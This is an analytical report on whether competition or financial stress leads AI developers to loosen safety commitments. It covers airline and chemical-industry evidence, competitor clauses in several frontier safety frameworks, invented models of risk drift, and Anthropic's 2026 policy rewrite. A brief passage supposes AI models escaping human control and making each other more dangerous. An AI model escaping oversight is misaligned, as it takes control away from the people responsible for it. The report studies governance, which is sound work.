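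### Profits and accidents at airlines

Airlines provide better evidence about how finances affect safety, because American regulators keep detailed records of both their accidents and their finances. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the expense of an accident could not explain the low profit. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

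A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose merely because some airlines' managers were bad at both profits and safety.

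The link seemed strongest at small airlines, and there was no clear effect at large ones. Rose found a sharper contrast in reports of incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at large airlines higher margins were associated with more reported incidents. Airlines report incidents themselves, so some of this may reflect how willing they were to report.

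Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration might supervise them more closely. The largest AI developers have similar access to money, but no equivalent inspectors supervise them. If supervision, rather than access to money, protected passengers on large airlines, a developer's size alone would not protect the users of its models.

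Peter Madsen later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, and found that accident risk was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target. According to BYU, the American university where he worked, an accident was 7% less likely for each 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its target. An airline that fell far short of its target was therefore safer, on average, than one that almost reached it, which complicates the idea that poorer airlines are simply less safe. Madsen did not think managers consciously traded safety for profit, but people take risks to reach a goal when they are close to it.

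Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied how airlines responded to crashes that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. An airline can sell aircraft that seem less safe and buy more reliable models, but this is expensive. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such a crash, and those with high profits by 29%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Less profitable airlines also responded more strongly to bad publicity. Gaba and Greve argue that a struggling airline might not survive another scandal, which fits the prediction that managers become cautious when survival is at stake.

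These findings can all be true. A company short of money may gradually cut back on maintenance and training, which passengers do not see, and still respond strongly and visibly after an accident. An AI developer short of money might likewise run fewer tests before a release but react strongly to a publicised failure. Its response to an incident would then be a poor guide to its everyday precautions.

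### A shared code without penalties

The chemical industry adopted a common safety code after a threat to its reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all members had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

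King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the American government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the total expected for its size and type of production.

Companies with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company or facility with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. The codes also covered more than emissions, and members may have reported their emissions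 more carefully.

King and Lenox warned that a shared code could act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike from outside. A company can then benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing the work the code requires. The study does not measure how stress affects safety, because the threat to the industry's reputation affected non-members too. But it does show that a threatened industry can converge on rules that do little to change what its members do.

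Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. After correcting for the fact that companies choose whether to join, they also found no reduction in pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists studied worker safety, and the programme does seem to have reduced accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

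One possible reason is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI developers should be more reliable in keeping promises to prevent failures that would hurt them directly, such as the theft of a model's weights, than promises to prevent harms that would fall mostly on strangers, such as those from biological weapons.

Responsible Care later became stricter, requiring every member from 2005 to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need impartial checks on members, and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline them. King and Lenox had already pointed to the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body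 could pass its findings to the government regulator. In one case the regulator then ordered a shutdown.

The AI frameworks of 2023 to 2025 resembled the early version of Responsible Care, because developers set their own thresholds and the industry imposed no penalties. California's fines and the outside evaluations that Illinois requires bring AI closer to the nuclear arrangement, at least on paper.

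### Revenue, spending and investors

None of the largest developers shows obvious signs of financial distress. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Such a large jump in under seven weeks suggests that the last two figures may not cover quite the same revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

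Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, mostly for computing. That averages $175 billion a year, two and a half times its highest reported annual revenue. Companies revise such plans, and spending may vary from year to year, but revenue growth, loans or investors would have to cover a gap this large.

So far investors have been willing to fund AI developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. It would sell only about 2% of the company at that price, which does not suggest financial distress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

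Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams, by contrast, belong to companies with large advertising profits. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. They can pay for much of this from their own earnings.

There is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors, but not that they are in financial distress. This dependence could still affect their safety commitments, because investors who paid for rapid growth may resist a long delay, though they may also fear the lawsuits that would follow a disaster. Smaller developers are more likely to be short of money, but this does not explain much of what they have done so far, since it is a poor guide to which signatories of the Seoul pledge never published a framework.

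### Telling the two kinds of stress apart

Competitive and financial stress often occur together. A developer that loses customers to a rival also loses revenue, and its investors become more cautious. The most useful evidence would come from events that change one kind of stress but not the other.

When a rival releases a much better model, competitive stress rises at every other developer, including those with plenty of money. If Google DeepMind and a developer short of cash both shortened their safety tests soon after, competition would be the likelier cause. If only the poorer one did, money would probably have played a part. A general fall in AI investment would instead raise financial stress, much more at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google, without changing which company had the best model.

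Knowing what a developer gave up would also help. Waiting three weeks for outside testers mainly takes time, which matters most in a race, while a large safety team mainly costs money. Monitoring that takes up 20% of a company's computing power is harder to classify, because the company could otherwise use those chips to catch up with a rival or to earn revenue.

Restoring a commitment can be as informative about a developer's motives as dropping one. If a developer restored a delay once its rivals had agreed to the same one, it had probably dropped the delay for fear of losing its position. If it restored the delay after raising money, while its rivals carried on as before, it had probably been short of funds. Madsen's findings on airlines suggest also examining the weeks before a funding round or planned launch, when a developer is close to its target.

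The timing and direction of changes to developers' rules help distinguish the three theories. A developer that kept its own rule while the leader changed its rule would fit the idea of rigidity under threat. A developer that missed its targets and then rewrote its rules without waiting for a rival would fit the behavioural theory. Rivalry would lead developers to change their rules soon after the leader and in the same direction, towards stricter rules as readily as looser ones.

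Outsiders currently have little evidence to judge whether competition or financial distress led a developer to loosen a safety commitment. They would need to know the developer's cash reserves, the conditions that investors attach to their money, and the dates of internal decisions. A stock-market listing would reveal the cash reserves, because listed companies must publish audited accounts. Developers' own explanations are less reliable, because blaming reckless competitors is more comfortable than admitting to needing money. But investment was plentiful up to September 2026, so competition is a better first guess than distress for any commitment that a leading developer loosened in that period.

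## Clauses that tie a developer's safeguards to its rivals' conduct

Some developers' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards, or judge its own models as less risky, because of what its rivals have released. OpenAI's clause is the most detailed, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it a day after the company published it.

### OpenAI's conditions

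OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework itself is slightly broader, because it also covers models that a rival has developed but not released. The rival's model must have High or Critical capability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, which are biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI self-improvement. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has such a model without comparable safeguards, it can change the level of safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it

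- assesses that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm",
- publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate this.

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests about biology, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 90% if it judged that overall risk would barely change and announced the decision. It could not go down to 60% or relax its computer-security safeguards. If the rival later improved to 95%, OpenAI would have to tighten its safeguards again to stay ahead, though the clause sets no deadline.

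Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously. Before any release that needs safeguards, an internal group assesses whether they are sufficient. It must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and whatever is public about their safeguards. The three conditions do not apply to this routine assessment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

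### The case for judging by marginal risk

OpenAI titles the clause "Marginal risk", meaning the extra harm a release could cause, given what is already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, contrasts this with absolute risk, the total amount. The brief describes marginal risk as a generally sensible measure and easier to estimate than absolute risk. The result depends on the baseline, which could be a human expert, the tools of an earlier year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. The same model can look far riskier against an old baseline than against a current one, as with OpenAI's and Amazon's biological thresholds.

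The best argument for using competitors as the baseline is that withholding a model does little good if people can freely use an equal one. A terrorist turned away by one company can go to another, while honest customers put up with refusals and delays that protect nobody. The money and computing power used for safeguards might prevent more harm elsewhere. Anthropic reasoned in its 2025 policy that if a rival had already passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from relaxing Anthropic's would be "small". OpenAI similarly argues that a careless rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk.

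The argument is strongest when anyone can download the rival model's weights, because the rival cannot recall the copies or add safeguards to them. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the rival's own computers, since the rival might fix it soon. The EU's Code of Practice may make a similar distinction. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their weights, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

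### Six developers and their wording

By October 2025, the twelve companies discussed earlier and the Shanghai AI Lab had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

| Developer | First version of the clause | What the developer considers | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, widened in October 2024 | Whether another developer has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Policy rebuilt in February 2026 |
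| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model" | New framework in April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | At first, whether others adopt similar protocols; later, how other public models compare | Reworded in September 2025; a comparison remains in the April 2026 version |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Help beyond existing tools, including open-weight models | METR listed no revision by December 2025 |
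| Amazon | 10 February 2025 | Help beyond other public research and existing tools | METR listed no revision by December 2025 |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | Whether a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Still in use in September 2026, with a rewrite under way |

Anthropic's first clause was much narrower than its second. The 2023 clause allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 clause required only that a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and to press the American government to regulate. Its current policy has a different condition, which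 depends on whether Anthropic leads its competitors.

Microsoft's and Amazon's passages are about how much danger a model adds, and do not mention relaxing safeguards. Amazon's also does not mention rival models, though "existing tools" could include them. Counting these two passages as competitor clauses therefore takes some interpretation.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* made comparison with other models part of its threshold. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had described. Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because the other company's model could also enable the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

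Meta has since replaced that document with one it described as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), so the old wording may no longer reflect its rules. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, computer security and loss of control. Meta (2026) reports that its model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the framework's "high risk" level before safeguards. Meta released the model in July 2026 after adding protections that, by its own assessment, reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area.

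Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but under version 3.1, of April 2026, it still considers, among other things, what other public models can do and how well protected they are when it decides whether a model with dangerous abilities is safe enough to release. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the marginal risk of its own release is "likely low". It can also accept its security for model weights as adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

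These passages contain fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind does not promise to announce that a rival's weak safeguards affected its decision, and it may match the rival's security, whereas OpenAI must stay ahead of the rival. The Substack review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the new version an improvement overall but found that it still relied on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards with rivals' for misuse, but not when deciding whether to release a model that has passed its threshold for automated AI research.

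OpenAI has two frameworks. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the first, the Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but it was still applying it when it rated Astra Critical in a September post. The second, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law, has no competitor clause. Its middle tier for biology uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline, which rivals cannot change. OpenAI must also publish any material change to this second framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. Because OpenAI has designated this framework under California's law, relaxing a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework would probably not excuse a breach of it.

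### Where the argument can fail

A developer that wants to use such a clause has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not raise total risk. Developers struggle to determine how dangerous even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have only a model card or a press release, which can be exaggerated. The rival's safeguards are also hard to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and others are hard to detect from a model's answers. Williams and colleagues also warn that a company may be biased, overrating its own protections and underrating its competitors', especially if it wants to cut costs.

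Even if a developer gets both judgements right, total risk may still rise, because would-be attackers do not necessarily use the most dangerous model available. They may not have heard of it, or may find it hard to run. They may also do better with two models than with one. Suppose, for example, that an attack has a planning stage and a laboratory stage. One model gives a 50% chance of success at planning and 10% in the laboratory, while another gives 10% and 50%. An attacker who uses only one of these models has a 5% chance of overall success (0.5 × 0.1), but an attacker who uses the first for planning and the second for laboratory work has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5).

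The argument also fails for accidents, because no attacker is choosing between models. If the rival's model gives dangerous health advice to one user in 100,000 and has 10 million users, it harms 100 people. If a company with 90 million users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, it harms another 900. Even with safeguards twice as good as the rival's, it would harm 450. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would allow this, though its condition about overall risk should prevent it.

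Williams and colleagues consider the argument weakest for loss of control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, running both roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and escaped models might also make each other more dangerous. Google DeepMind chose not to compare safeguards at its AI research threshold, which is consistent with this concern.

Other industries also use marginal risk, but seldom in this form. A European transport principle requires new systems to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Competitor clauses can instead make the least careful company the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

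### One defector, or many small steps

Williams and colleagues say that even perfect assessments could leave everyone less safe. In their first scenario, one company abandons its safeguards and the others lower theirs at about the same time to avoid falling behind. In the second, every company makes changes too small to cause concern, and nobody notices how much they add up to. The Frontier Model Forum, to which most of these developers belong, has also warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

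In an invented example of the first scenario, five developers each have a model that causes 1 unit of expected harm a year, for a total of 5. One developer drops most of its safeguards and its model's expected harm rises to 3, which brings the total to 7. If the other four respond by relaxing their own safeguards until each model causes 2.7 units, the total becomes 13.8. Each of the four is still safer than the defector, but together they have added 6.8 units of expected harm, compared with the defector's 2.

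Defenders of marginal risk could reply that these harms do not simply add up. If every attacker used the most dangerous model, only the defector's 3 units would matter and the other four would have added nothing. For misuse, the dispute is largely about how closely attackers' behavior matches this assumption.

The slow version does not depend on that dispute. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all five developers start at 1 unit of risk, and that each may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest rival model and always uses the full 10%. Developer A releases a model at 1.1, B follows at 1.21, and by the end of the first round E is at 1.61. The table also shows what happens if all five release at the same moment in each round and can compare their models only with those from the previous round.

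| Round | Riskiest model, releasing in turn | Total, releasing in turn | Total, releasing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 17.4 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 28.1 | 7.3 |

After four rounds of releasing in turn, the total is more than five times its starting value, and no developer has broken its rule. If attackers all choose the riskiest model, harm has grown even more, by a factor of 6.7. Releasing in turn is worse because each developer can treat an increase from a few weeks ago as the new baseline.

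A fixed ceiling would stop the drift. If no model may exceed 1.5 units, all five developers reach that level in the second round and the total stays at 7.5 from then on. The total could still grow if more developers joined, so a regulator concerned with total harm would have to lower the ceiling as the industry grew. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded largely lacked an explicit limit, and they point out that having one also makes it easier to see when standards weaken.

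Public notice alone would not stop the drift, because in the fourth round E could truthfully announce that its model was only 10% riskier than the riskiest alternative. Notice would help more if E also had to compare the model with the starting point, because a government or customer would then see the 6.7 figure and could object.

Proof that the rival's model is comparable prevents drift caused by mistakes. Suppose developers promise only to match the riskiest rival, but each overestimates that rival's risk by 10%. This produces the same numbers as in the table, even though no developer intends to exceed its rivals' risk. Accurate comparisons would keep every model at 1 unit. They would not prevent the increase under the original rule, under which developers raise the risk on purpose.

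OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival adds a margin for error. If a developer aims to be 10% less risky than its rival but overestimates the rival's risk by 10%, its model ends up at 0.99 of the rival's level (0.9 × 1.1), so risk does not drift upward. If it overestimates by 20%, the result is 1.08 and the drift resumes at 8% a step. OpenAI's clause therefore protects against gradual drift if its estimates are good, but it has no fixed ceiling and does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk. It protects less against the defector, since all four followers in the first scenario remained safer than the company they followed.

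### Whether anyone has used a clause

Williams and colleagues do not identify any developer that had invoked its clause by October 2025. In its published decisions in 2026, OpenAI moved towards stronger safeguards. It required them for Astra, and in November it described sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its clause, so its silence is some evidence that it has not made one. Google DeepMind's silence is much weaker evidence, because the company can take rivals' weak safeguards into account in an ordinary release decision without announcing it.

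A developer may also have legal reasons not to invoke its clause. Adding a safeguard shows that the developer knew about a danger, so if it removed the safeguard and harm followed, it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It could argue that the harm would have happened anyway, but some courts would reject that argument. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops an asbestos disease after working at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

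### Imitation as a written rule

Organisation theorists usually have to infer imitation from what companies do. With a competitor clause, a developer states in advance that it may change its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. If OpenAI ever used its clause, it would have to acknowledge that the rival's conduct had influenced it, so nobody would need to establish this by comparing dates or wording.

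Copying of this kind would be closer to rivalry-based imitation than to an information cascade, although OpenAI and Anthropic's stated reason is that their safeguards would achieve less, and none of the frameworks openly mentions competitive disadvantage. It would not be a cascade because OpenAI would not be assuming that the careless rival knew something it didn't. The clause applies only when the rival has made the world more dangerous. It permits OpenAI to move towards a less careful rival but does not oblige it to follow a more careful one.

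In theory, such a clause could discourage rivals from dropping their safeguards, much as a shop's promise to match any lower price can discourage competitors from cutting prices. A developer gains little by dropping its safeguards if others will soon do the same. But OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and assess the consequences, which would give the rival a head start.

Developers may have written these clauses independently. Any company that makes a burdensome promise has a reason to want a way out if its rivals do not make the same promise, and lawyers at six companies could have thought of that separately. Marginal risk was also already a familiar idea in AI research and in other industries. Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon published their clauses within eight days of one another, around the deadline for the Paris summit, which left little time to borrow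 from each other. The clauses also have little wording in common.

OpenAI is the developer most likely to have borrowed its clause from Anthropic. Its clause came six months after Anthropic's wider version and has a similar structure. In both, if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, the developer may lower its own but must say something about this in public. OpenAI may also have borrowed the names of its reports from Anthropic, and these appear in the same two documents, which makes it more likely that OpenAI's staff consulted Anthropic's policy when writing their own. However, OpenAI's clause omits Anthropic's promise to lobby for regulation, and it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which Anthropic's policy did not require of Anthropic.

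## Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic was the first developer to publish such a policy, so the change is a rare chance to see whether rivals follow when a leading company loosens a rule.

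### The old stopping rule

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next safety level were not ready. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It also set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not yet in place.

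First, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. If safeguards against misuse were missing, Anthropic would delay a release but not training. It expected withdrawals and deletions to be rare.

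| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test warns that a model is near the next safety level | Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, and the required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and one of two conditions about rivals holds |
| Training | Pauses until the next level's security measures are ready | Pauses for equally or more capable models until security meets the standard | Anthropic delays development "as needed" |
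| Release | A level 3 model stays back until expert testers fail to get catastrophically useful help | Interim measures, or else withdrawal | Anthropic delays release "as needed" |
| Stored weights | Locked down, possibly deleted | Isolated, or else deleted | No rule on deletion |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it acknowledges the risk and lobbies for regulation | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

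### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.0 requires a delay in two situations, both involving a model that Anthropic calls "highly capable". For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. A model that reaches a biological threshold no longer triggers a pause, though Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models.

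In the first situation, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to one. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, competitors have such models or soon will, and Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all of them can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

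Suppose that Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January and needs until July to make a strong case for its safety. If the nearest rival is a year behind, Anthropic must wait until July. If Anthropic learns in April that a careless rival will have an equally capable model in May, it no longer has to wait. This is true even if another close rival is careful, because when rivals are close, Anthropic has to wait only if all of them are careful.

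Version 3.0 also changes how Anthropic must handle uncertainty. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. Since the leading companies keep their best models in-house, clear evidence that nobody else is close may be hard to get.

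### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are not "hard commitments" but on which it publicly grades itself. The goals include keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Within six weeks, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems and finishing an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. These were early steps, and neither shows that Anthropic will meet the harder goals.

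Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. The report must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals pose anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy. In that case, the report must also describe how Anthropic has pressed for regulation.

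An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer sees an almost complete version and may publish criticism of Anthropic, but not trade secrets.

Version 3.0 also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer protect its weights even against well-resourced attackers, including states. Version 2.2 required Anthropic itself to secure its weights against theft by states at its highest AI research threshold, unless it lowered its safeguards because of a careless rival. Now Anthropic promises only to do research, monitor and report at that point, unless one of the two situations that require delay applies.

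Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July without restoring the old promise or changing the two situations that require delay. Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified that Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances, a freedom it already had and used later in the year. In the current text, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" such a pause. Version 3.2 (29 April) tightened oversight by giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

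Version 3.3 (26 May) reworded the higher of the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The old wording, read literally, already covered many models. The new wording covers a model that could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred world leaders in the field.

Version 3.4 (8 July) requires Anthropic to say so if it removes something from a public Risk Report, but it also lets the company show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. The version also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. AI must double the rate of progress, and progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and AI tools keep it at that rate when it would otherwise have slowed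 to threefold, AI has doubled the rate of progress, since two threefold increases make a ninefold one, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic explained that such a trend might continue without speeding up. METR still listed version 3.4 as current in November 2026.

### Anthropic's assessment of the old policy

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it also assessed how well the earlier versions had worked. It wrote that the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards, particularly the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests, and that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible at reasonable cost. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, though METR's outline better explains much of the similarity. Some companies had since introduced similar classifiers, and lawmakers in California, New York and Europe had begun to require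 frameworks.

Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It judged that this had not happened. Models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which Anthropic could not show that the risk was low or that it was high, so its own precautions gave others little reason to take any. It also judged that governments had moved slowly and that the American debate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

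Anthropic had left the higher safety levels mostly undefined, but it now also thought some of their requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited a study by RAND, an American research institute, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

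### Competition, an unworkable rule or politics

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stressed competition in explaining the change. According to Futurism, he told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

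Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another main reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that the change was mainly about correcting design flaws, and that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral, but he describes the flaws in detail.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore had no realistic target to work towards. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because finding that they had those capabilities could have been extremely damaging to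 the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

The policy's history supports part of this, because Anthropic had already narrowed one requirement shortly before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Its only change was that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it made the change because theft by such insiders had little to do with the dangers the standard addressed. Karnofsky wrote that some staff had thought the standard did cover these insiders, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

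If the old rule was unworkable, that would explain why Anthropic dropped it before reaching the higher thresholds, but not why the new rule takes the form it does. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, even though the same safeguards would be just as hard to build then. Whether it must delay now depends on its rivals, which suggests that competition was decisive. The text cannot show whether Anthropic mainly feared losing business or sincerely believed that pausing while others continued would make the world less safe, because either motive could have produced the same clause.

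The political climate mattered at least indirectly, since Anthropic would not have had to pause alone if regulation had bound every developer. But Karnofsky said the change was not prompted by a sudden loss of hope in regulation, as the outlook for regulation had been poor for some time.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US Department of Defense that February over how the military could use Claude. The timing led some people to speculate that the company had dropped its promise under government pressure. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the dispute, and Karnofsky's year of preparation makes it unlikely that the dispute started the rewrite. The rules on what customers may do with Anthropic's models are also in a separate document, its usage policy, rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The dispute might still have influenced when Anthropic published the new version,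 but only internal records could show this.

### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

Some critics had never believed the promise. Before version 3 of the policy, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause, that Anthropic would probably not pause in practice, and that the way the policy was presented had misled people concerned about AI safety. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever trusted the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He asked for credit for having called it empty, and a reader asked where he had done so.

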